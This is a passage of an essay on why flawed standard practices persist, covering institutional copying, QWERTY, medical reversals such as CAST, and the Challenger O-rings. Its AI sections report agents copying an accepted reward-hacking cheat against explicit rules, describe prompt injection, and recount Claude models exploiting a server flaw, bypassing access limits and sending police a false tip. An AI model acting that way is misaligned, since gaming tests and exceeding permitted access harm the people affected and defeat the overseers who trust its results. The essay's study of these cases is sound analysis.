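Organisations sometimes adopt a practice because others expect it of them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike partly because they face pressure from governments and from other organisations they depend on. DiMaggio and Powell also thought that managers who don't know what works will copy organisations that seem successful, and that professionals who trained at the same schools will bring the same habits to every employer. They argued that conforming can help an organisation win contracts and hire ambitious staff without making it any better at its work.

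In an information cascade, people copy a practice because they think the crowd is probably right. But a company that copies to look respectable would benefit even if it knew the practice was useless, so new evidence against the practice may not change what the company does until its customers or regulators hear of the evidence and stop expecting the practice.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied American cities that reformed their civil services between 1880 and 1935. At first, a city's size, population and politics helped predict whether it would adopt the reforms. Later these features predicted much less, apparently because people had come to expect the reforms of any properly run city. James Westphal and colleagues (1997) found a similar pattern when they studied total quality management, a fashionable system for improving how organisations work, in more than 2,700 American hospitals.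 Early adopters tended to adapt the system to their own needs and became more efficient. Later ones tended to copy the usual version, which improved their reputation more than their efficiency. If that is typical, anyone judging whether a practice works should look mainly at who adopted it early and why.

The safety frameworks of AI developers may have spread partly for the same reason. Nobody knows yet which tests and safeguards would prevent a disaster. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded sixteen AI companies to promise to publish frameworks. A leading developer without one would now look careless, so most of these companies would probably have one whether or not it made their models safer.

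### Keyboards, chips and the cost of switching

People may also stick with a practice because changing it would be too expensive. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Early typewriters jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession, and David traced the QWERTY layout to efforts in the 1870s to prevent this. Typists then learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, which employers bought because typists knew the layout. In the 1930s August Dvorak designed a rival layout that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

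Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed, and that Dvorak, who stood to profit from his layout, had probably been involved in them. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government by Earle Strong, who retrained ten typists on the Dvorak keyboard. The typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who were also given extra training. Other studies put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent.

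Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that David's example is weak, since there is little good evidence that QWERTY was the wrong choice. But even if QWERTY is a good layout, its popularity is uninformative because switching takes so much effort. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and Dvorak would save a typist 4% of her typing time. She would have to type for 2,500 hours to recover the time spent retraining, so she might sensibly stay with the slower keyboard. The survival of a standard practice shows at most that no known alternative is better by enough to justify the effort of switching. When switching is easy, this is quite strong evidence in favour of the practice.

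Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that markets limit how bad a standard can get. If a rival product is much better, its owner can profit by helping people switch, for instance by paying for their training. This is a good argument for keyboards, because the typist or her employer benefits from the extra speed. It is weaker for something like a safety test, where most of the benefit may go to strangers who aren't paying for it.

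The available computer chips can make it hard for AI researchers to switch methods. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hardware held back neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, for decades. Researchers knew the main method for training them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to show what the networks could do, and much of the field worked on other approaches. This changed when researchers began training them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games. In 2012, a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores. A year later, a team led from Stanford trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

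Hooker's case is more convincing than David's, because neural networks did eventually outperform the approaches that had been more popular. Anyone who argued in 1995 that neural networks must be inferior because few researchers used them would have been wrong. The same argument could now be wrong about some idea that runs badly on today's chips. Hooker warns that specialised hardware makes such ideas increasingly expensive to explore, since companies design new chips around methods that are already successful.

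### Why common practices look right

People tend to approve of what they see others doing, which protects a practice once it is common. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) tested this in nine experiments. Participants watched other people play a game in which each player received some money and chose whether to keep it or invest it for the group's benefit. As the Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) explains, participants always rated generosity above selfishness. But they judged either behaviour more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players did it. They were also less willing to pay to punish selfishness when it was common.

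*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with a total of 2,671 people. Participants answered questions about a behaviour, were told that either 20% or 80% of people did it, and answered again. They saw the behaviour as more moral after hearing 80% and less moral after hearing 20%, and the high figure had the larger effect. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour than for matters of fairness or convention, so hearing that "everyone does it" may excuse an unfair practice more easily than a dangerous one.

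Unfairness can also seem more acceptable when it results from common behaviour. *Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* reports three experiments with 905 people, who judged the same unequal payoffs less harshly when they came from a common action than from a rare one. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that people's moral judgements followed what was common in their own group more closely than what was common in other groups. AI developers who compare themselves mainly with other AI developers may therefore come to see an industry habit as acceptable while outsiders still object to it.

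Outside the laboratory the evidence is less clear. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* used a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries and found that people tend to think questionable behaviour is more justified if they think it is more common. A survey like this can't show which belief came first. Someone who cheats on his taxes might persuade himself both that everyone does it and that it is fine.

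People also seem to favour arrangements that already exist. In 2009 the psychologist Scott Eidelman and colleagues published five studies on what they called the existence bias. In one, they told students that their university required a certain number of credit hours and was considering a different number. The students rated whichever requirement they believed to be in force as better. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes a follow-up which found that age helps too. People rated a piece of chocolate as tastier if the researchers said the brand had been on sale for 73 years rather than three. Nobody mentioned the brand's age when asked for their reasons.

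The first of these results may not be very robust. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, repeated the credit-hours design with 137 students, who on average did not prefer the existing requirement. But they did demand more justification for changing it. On a nine-point scale of how much justification an option needed, they gave a requirement 6.4 if it would be a change and 5.3 if it was already in force. They gave it 5.6 for a new programme with no existing requirement, so they seem to have raised the standard for change more than they lowered it for the status quo. Across seven samples with 535 people, the standard for changing was 0.69 standard deviations higher than the standard for staying, a moderate to large effect.

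Some of this caution is reasonable, since change has drawbacks and people have at least tried the existing arrangement. But it gives a standard practice an advantage that critics have to overcome, regardless of how well the practice works. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) suggests that this advantage is larger among people who generally dislike change.

Comparing a standard practice with an alternative could show whether it works, but people often object to such experiments. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from healthcare to the design of self-driving cars. In one, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that he printed the precautions on doctors' badges, others that he put them on posters, and others that he randomly assigned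 patients to doctors with badges or to rooms with posters, to find out which saved more lives. Participants often rated the experiment as less appropriate than imposing either badges or posters on everyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this the "A/B illusion", after "A/B test", the name technology companies use for such comparisons.

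Robert Mislavsky and colleagues found that people don't dislike a company's experiment more than they dislike the worse of the two policies in it, so people who object to an experiment may only be objecting to one of its policies. Meyer's team replied in 2020 with studies in which the same people judged both policies and the experiment. Many approved of both policies but still objected to an experiment comparing them. If that attitude is widespread, a company may face more criticism for testing a standard practice than for continuing it untested.

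### AI agents that copied an accepted cheat

AI systems can also pick up bad practices from each other. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and carries out tasks with little supervision, and developers increasingly deploy agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, testing whether cheating would spread through such teams.

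Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Some instead cheated by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it, which the instructions expressly forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, an increase that Vaid traced mostly to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest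 work.

Those teams produced their own cheats, so other differences between the teams might have contributed to the gap. In another experiment, Vaid planted the cheats. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model he used most, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model he tested, reported the faulty test all 84 times it was shown an accepted cheat.

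The agents may have copied the cheats because they took acceptance as permission. One wrote in its reasoning that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable", which is very close to the defence human developers offer. Such reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acted as it did, but the labels did affect copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

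That 68% suggests permission is only part of the explanation. A teammate's cheat also showed the agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and he labelled nothing as accepted. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents met the second problem in the same conversation as the first. Of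 those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the agents ran on a single model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work. The experiments still show unusually clearly how a bad practice can become standard, because the test that the cheats passed is known to be wrong. They also suggest that objections work best before a practice has been marked as accepted. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% of them cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the cheat was already labelled as accepted.

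## Harmful practices that were once standard in medicine and spaceflight

A harmful practice can stay standard for years because nobody compares it with an alternative. Medicine has the best-documented cases, because researchers sometimes test treatments that doctors already use, and a few of those trials have found that the treatment was killing patients. A harmful practice can also survive when people inspect its results closely. NASA's engineers repeatedly found damage in the space shuttle's boosters but approved the next launch each time, partly because the damaged boosters had worked.

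### Heart-rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

Some people who survive a heart attack die suddenly later, when their heart falls into a chaotic rhythm. By the 1980s, cardiologists knew that this happened more often to survivors with many extra heartbeats, called premature ventricular contractions. Several drugs, including encainide and flecainide, reliably suppressed the extra beats. According to Prasad and Cifu's *The reversal of cardiology practices* (2013), doctors widely believed that the drugs would therefore save lives, and prescribing them became standard.

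Extra beats might, however, only be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not protect the patient. Doctors couldn't easily check this with their own patients. Patients whose extra beats disappeared on the drugs tended to live longer than those whose extra beats persisted, but a later analysis suggested that the first group had been at lower risk to begin with.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987. Doctors first gave each patient one of the drugs to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. If it did, the patient entered the main part of the trial and received either that drug or a placebo, at random. So in every patient compared, the drug had already done what doctors prescribed it to do.

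Recruitment for CAST was slow because many cardiologists thought it unethical to let a patient risk getting the placebo. Their objection would have been a good one if they had known that the drugs worked, but they had only the reasoning about extra beats and no trial to confirm it. The people running CAST shared some of this confidence, since they had originally planned a statistical test that looked only for a benefit.

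In April 1989 they stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide, because too many were dying. The final count, published in 1991, covered an average of ten months per patient:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs had more than doubled the death rate. The investigators went on testing a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that trial early too. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who weren't taking it.

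Prasad and Cifu give two possible explanations. Either the extra beats don't cause the deaths, or suppressing the beats helps but the drugs do more harm in some other way. Doctors could stop prescribing the drugs without knowing which explanation was right.

An individual doctor had little chance of noticing even an effect this large. Out of 20 such patients, on average 1.7 would die within ten months on the drugs and 0.7 without them. One extra death among people who had recently had heart attacks would not have seemed unusual, and the doctor would probably have blamed the heart disease. Thousands of doctors could therefore have watched their patients carefully and still kept prescribing the drugs.

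Prasad and Cifu cite an estimate that the practice killed 50,000 Americans. In the trial, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients over ten months. At that rate, 50,000 deaths would mean roughly a million patients treated for that long. The estimate is hard to check because the true figure depends on how many people took the drugs, for how long, and how closely they resembled the people in the trial. Even 5,000 deaths would make this one of the deadliest mistakes in modern medicine.

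### Advice to lay babies on their fronts

For much of the twentieth century, doctors and childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*, one of the best-selling books of the century, gave this advice from the mid-1950s, mainly for the plausible reason that a baby lying on its back might choke if it vomited. But front sleeping greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), in which an apparently healthy baby dies without explanation, usually while asleep.

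Ruth Gilbert and colleagues (2005) pooled studies comparing babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) with babies who didn't, to find out what the evidence available in each year showed. By 1970, the odds of SIDS in the combined studies were about 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. By 1986, five studies comparing front sleeping with all other positions gave a ratio of 3.0. Britain did not launch its national campaign for back sleeping until 1991, and the United States did not launch one until 1994. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

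The evidence in 1970 was weaker than that estimate may suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 1.15 to 7.47, so the added risk might have been small. The studies were also observational, and families who put their babies to sleep on their fronts may have differed in other ways. A cautious doctor could reasonably have wanted more data, but continuing to recommend front sleeping is harder to defend, because the fear of choking had even less evidence behind it. The estimate also depends on parents in the 1970s following new advice as readily as parents did in the 1990s, when SIDS deaths fell by half or more in several countries after campaigns like Britain's.

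Before CAST, nobody had run the comparison needed to reveal the harm. Several researchers had made such a comparison for babies' sleeping positions, but the people advising parents did not put the results together. Parents and doctors were unlikely to notice the danger themselves, because SIDS killed roughly two babies in every thousand in Britain in the 1980s and nearly every family that followed the advice had a healthy child.

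### How often established treatments fail

CAST and the advice about sleeping position are famous partly because they were so bad, so they can't tell us how often standard practices fail. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, tried to measure this by going through ten years of *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 1,344 articles about medical practices, most of them on new treatments. The other 363 tested a practice that was already established:

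| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 146 | 40.2% |
| Reaffirmed | 138 | 38.0% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 21.8% |

A medical reversal is a finding that an established practice is no better than doing less or than the practice it replaced. Many reversed practices wasted money and effort without killing anyone. For example, doctors used to put stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, into many patients with stable heart disease. In a trial of more than 2,000 such patients, routinely adding stents to medication did not make them less likely to die or to have a heart attack or stroke over the next 4.6 years.

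In several of the cardiology failures, as in CAST, a treatment improved a measurement without improving patients' health. In one trial, more than 2,700 people on kidney dialysis took either a cholesterol-lowering statin or a placebo. After three months, the statin group's harmful cholesterol was 43% lower on average. But over a median of 3.8 years, the statin group had no fewer heart attacks, strokes or deaths than the placebo group. Doctors probably expected statins to help dialysis patients because they help many others, such as people who have already had a heart attack.

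The 40% doesn't describe medical practice in general, because researchers don't choose what to test at random. They are more likely to test a treatment if someone already doubts it, and nobody runs a trial comparing setting a broken leg with leaving it alone. Prasad and Cifu came close to treating the figure as the failure rate of medicine when they wrote that nearly half of medical practices "may be in error". They gave it as 46%, although 146 out of 363 is 40.2%.

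Suppose there are 1,000 established practices. Specialists doubt 200 of them, and half of those don't work. They trust the other 800, and 5% of those don't work. In total, 140 practices don't work, or 14%. If researchers test 100 of the doubted practices and 40 of the trusted ones, they can expect to find 50 failures in the first group and two in the second. That is 52 of the 140 tested, or 37%. Even though every test is accurate, the failure rate among the tested practices is more than twice the rate among all 1,000.

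The numbers in that example are invented, so they can't be used to correct the survey. Journals may add to the exaggeration if editors prefer surprising results. There is also some bias in the other direction, because doctors who are sure of a treatment can prevent a trial of it, as some nearly did with CAST. If they succeed and the treatment doesn't work, that failure is left out of the survey.

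*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, published in 2019, searched mostly different journals and years and found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, so they couldn't count as reversals. Of the remaining 1,644, about 24% were reversals. The lower rate may partly reflect a stricter procedure, which excluded 19 apparent reversals because broader reviews of the evidence contradicted them. Broader reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 that remained, and for the rest such reviews were inconclusive or hadn't been done.

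The 2019 review also counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside trials, even if most doctors didn't. Some of its 396 reversals therefore involved practices that were never standard.

Despite these limits, the surveys give reason not to rely on professional consensus alone. Doctors train for years and usually care whether their patients recover, but hundreds of treatments still became established even though they were no better than less treatment. The 40% figure is more informative about doubtful practices than about practices in general. It suggests that a treatment specialists already seriously doubt has a substantial chance of failing a proper test, however many doctors use it.

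Official guidelines can also rest on weak evidence. Prasad and Cifu report that only 11% of the guidelines from two leading American heart associations rested on the highest grade of evidence, and 48% on the lowest. In the early 2000s, guidelines set a target resting heart rate of below 80 beats per minute for patients with atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, based on expert opinion. A trial of more than 600 patients later found that patients did no worse with a limit of 110, which was much easier to achieve.

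### The damage that NASA learned to accept

The space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in sections. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between sections to stop hot gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup for the first. A layer of putty was supposed to keep the gas away from both, so under the original design neither ring should have burned.

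NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, and engineers took them apart. The record of the presidential commission that later investigated the *Challenger* disaster shows how their response to damage changed:

| Launch | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (2nd flight) | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first O-ring | Blamed holes in the putty and kept flying |
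| February 1984 (10th) | Erosion in two joints, up to 0.040 inches deep | Calculated that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches and accepted that some would occur |
| August 1984 (12th) | Soot behind a first O-ring, so gas had got past it | Kept flying |
| January 1985 (15th) | More soot than before, after the coldest launch so far | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 (17th) | A first O-ring in a nozzle joint had burned through, and the second was damaged | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight |

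The 1984 decision was based on test evidence. Thiokol had tested an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing and found that it still sealed at three times the pressure inside a booster. The calculated maximum loss was 0.090 inches, so the engineers believed they had a narrow margin. But in the original design the rings were not supposed to burn at all, and the engineers were now working out how much burning the rings could survive.

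In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The next month, Thiokol told NASA's headquarters that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical" but that it was safe to keep flying if technicians checked the joints for leaks. The shuttle kept flying with the old joint while engineers worked on a better one.

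On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for *Challenger*'s launch site was well below freezing. Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal quickly, and recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest on any earlier flight. NASA managers pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to be the explanation.

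That argument was based only on flights with O-ring damage. When the commission later added the flights without damage, the pattern became much clearer. Only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged O-rings, while every launch below 61°F had them. The engineers had this information that evening but left the undamaged flights off their chart.

Boisjoly later said that the engineers had to prove in that discussion that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. They could not prove it was unsafe, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The joint that failed was at an estimated 28°F when *Challenger* took off the next morning. Gas burned through it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

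### Why reasonable people kept saying yes

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Many people had concluded that NASA's managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan began with much the same suspicion, but she rejected it after years of studying records and interviews. She called what went wrong the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because none has yet caused a disaster.

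In Vaughan's account, the engineers repeatedly found something the design did not allow for, investigated it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next launch succeeded, and when they found damage again, they started from the earlier decision. Each new problem was only a little worse than one they had already accepted. To object in 1985, an engineer would have had to explain why he had signed off on something similar in 1984. Senior managers received summaries that left out much of the engineers' doubt.

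The warning signs were also less obvious at the time than they look in a table. A flight with O-ring damage might be followed by one without any. The engineers were dealing with many other problems too, because the shuttle was an experimental machine and something unexpected happened on every flight.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years from 1981 to 1985 better than the evening before the launch, when some of the people who knew most about the joint openly objected and managers overruled them. She accepted that NASA was under pressure to launch, but argued that people had come to treat this pressure as part of the job, and that the managers thought they were holding the engineers to NASA's usual standards of evidence. Those standards suited the case poorly, since nobody could have good data on a launch colder than any before it.

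Her account is unsettling because the shuttle programme showed many signs of a trustworthy practice. The engineers inspected the results, ran tests, kept records and reviewed every launch. A developer who says that its experts formally approved a practice therefore offers better evidence than one who says only that everyone does it. But a critic should still ask whether the approvals rested on anything besides earlier approvals.

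### Richard Feynman on past survival

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized this reasoning in an appendix to its report. He compared it to Russian roulette, where surviving the first pull of the trigger is little comfort for the next. When a flight with a damaged O-ring succeeded, the success alone didn't show whether the damage was harmless or the crew was lucky.

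Feynman also objected to how NASA used the term "safety factor". Some officials argued that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because they had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which they would fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Engineers who didn't expect the crack don't know what will make it grow, so they can't be confident that the next one will stop at a third.

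Feynman found that NASA engineers tended to put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' odds, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Solid-fuel rockets in general had failed about once in 25 flights, though he thought extra care might bring this down to between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100.

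The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* could do little to settle the disagreement:

| True chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

A run of 24 safe flights is only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate of the risk as under the engineers', so it was very weak evidence for the managers' estimate. It would have been much better evidence against a risk as high as one in five per flight, because the chance of 24 safe flights would then have been less than 1%. But when disasters are rare, a few dozen successes are almost no evidence about whether the risk is acceptable.

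The engineers' figure was about right. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The second was *Columbia*, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in its wing. The design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but pieces had been coming loose since the first flight, and NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as a repair job.

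### AI agents that worked last time

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He was concerned about agents that read material from strangers, such as web pages and emails, and can also take actions with serious consequences. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Nobody has found a reliable way to prevent this.

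In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as dependable although they know it isn't. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies gradually relax their precautions or stop having a person check what the agent does, reasoning that "it worked last time". He thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a headline-grabbing loss.

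Past success may be even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker can wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing, whereas cold weather came by chance. A company may have a safe record only because nobody has yet tried hard to attack its agents.

The comparison is less exact in other respects. NASA had a written design requirement, and a burned O-ring plainly departed from it. Many companies that deploy agents never had a rule requiring a person to approve each action, so they may have started with weak precautions rather than drifted into them. Rehberger also describes a general tendency, and the quoted passages don't measure how much oversight companies have dropped. Showing that a particular company had normalised a risk would require knowing what its rule was, when it began making exceptions, and how it responded to warnings.

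### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

Anthropic's case is better documented. In October 2026 it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several ways its Claude models had misused this or similar access during internal work. They had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

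On 18 July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September.

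Whether this is another *Challenger*, with a company growing used to a dangerous shortcut until something went wrong, depends on how routine live internet access was and whether it broke a rule. Live access was clearly routine for one type of test. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic said that public web-search benchmarks run on the live internet by default. These benchmarks are easiest to run on the real web, and a developer that ran them offline might get scores that nobody could compare with its competitors'.

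Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. An outside company's test environment was supposed to be closed off, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. After these incidents, Anthropic made it the default to run cybersecurity tests without internet access, but accepted that some might need it.

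It is harder to establish how many evaluations had live internet access overall. In a search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access. The 1.9% is not an estimate of the share of evaluations with live access, because a transcript could be flagged just for containing a web address, and the collection included training runs and other material besides evaluations.

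So live access was normal for at least one common type of test, where it broke no known safety rule. In the three cybersecurity incidents it did break the rules, but by accident and without anyone's approval. Both situations differ somewhat from the one Vaughan described, in which engineers knew about the damage and decided, flight after flight, that it was acceptable.

Anthropic's problem seems to have been mostly that it wasn't looking. It said it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. An incident from January 2026 went unnoticed until August. This is closer to the history of infant sleeping position, where the evidence existed for years before anyone combined it.

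One part of the record resembles the O-ring case more closely, because people saw warnings and explained them away. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. It suspects that such flaws, which can teach a model to cheat, contributed to the incidents. However, the warnings concerned training, not live access during evaluations.

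Anthropic also responded differently from NASA, which imposed a constraint after the worst O-ring damage and then waived it for every flight. Anthropic first cut off access only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, then extended the ban to the rest after finding cases that did little damage. Search Engine Journal reports that the ban will last until Anthropic confirms that its safeguards reliably catch this kind of behaviour. It also reports that Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

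Anthropic tested its new safeguards on the cases it had reported, and they blocked every one. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and the false police tip had gone unnoticed for more than two months. A better test would be whether the safeguards catch behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

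## Standard methods in AI research and what retests found

AI researchers have retested several of their field's standard methods, with results as mixed as those in medicine. Training methods are easier to retest, because a researcher can train one model the usual way and another with an alternative, then compare them. Methods of testing models are harder to check, because researchers rely on those tests to judge which model is better. A company using a bad training method may find out when a rival overtakes it on a benchmark, but a bad benchmark can mislead both companies for years.

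### The 2020 rule for model size

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Developers measure the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The computing power needed depends on both:

arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from experiments with small models that developers should use most of any extra computing power to make the model larger. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text.

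Over the next two years, companies built much larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text. The table also shows two later models that broke with the rule:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
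| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the rule. They trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing budget. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so GPT-3 had been trained on less than a tenth of the text that suited its size. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much computing power as DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%.

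By the end of 2021, OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia had all trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens. Much of the case for doing so came from one OpenAI paper, so the companies' agreement was closer to one piece of evidence for the practice than to four.

It took longer to establish why the 2020 rule was wrong. Developers usually make large adjustments to a model early in training and smaller ones later. Hoffmann's team thought the error came from measuring models before this schedule had finished, which made short training runs look worse than they were. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and traced the error mainly to other details, such as how Kaplan's team had counted the computation in a model's final layer. That year, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found a mistake in one of the three methods Hoffmann's team had used to estimate the best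 ratio. Correcting it brought that method's estimate into line with the other two, which supported the Chinchilla result.

Even so, developers often depart from the Chinchilla ratio. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts the range in use at 1 to more than 50 times the Chinchilla amount of text, and Llama 3 8B used even more. This is consistent with Hoffmann's result, which was about getting the best model from a given training budget. A company also pays for computing power whenever someone uses its model, and a small model is cheaper to run. If millions of people will use the model, it can make sense to train a small one for far longer than the ratio recommends. So a developer who defends 20 tokens per parameter as standard practice still has to say which costs it is trying to keep down.

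### AdamW and its rivals

During training, an algorithm called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. For years, nearly all developers of language models have used one called AdamW. It adjusts each parameter w like this:

new w = w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

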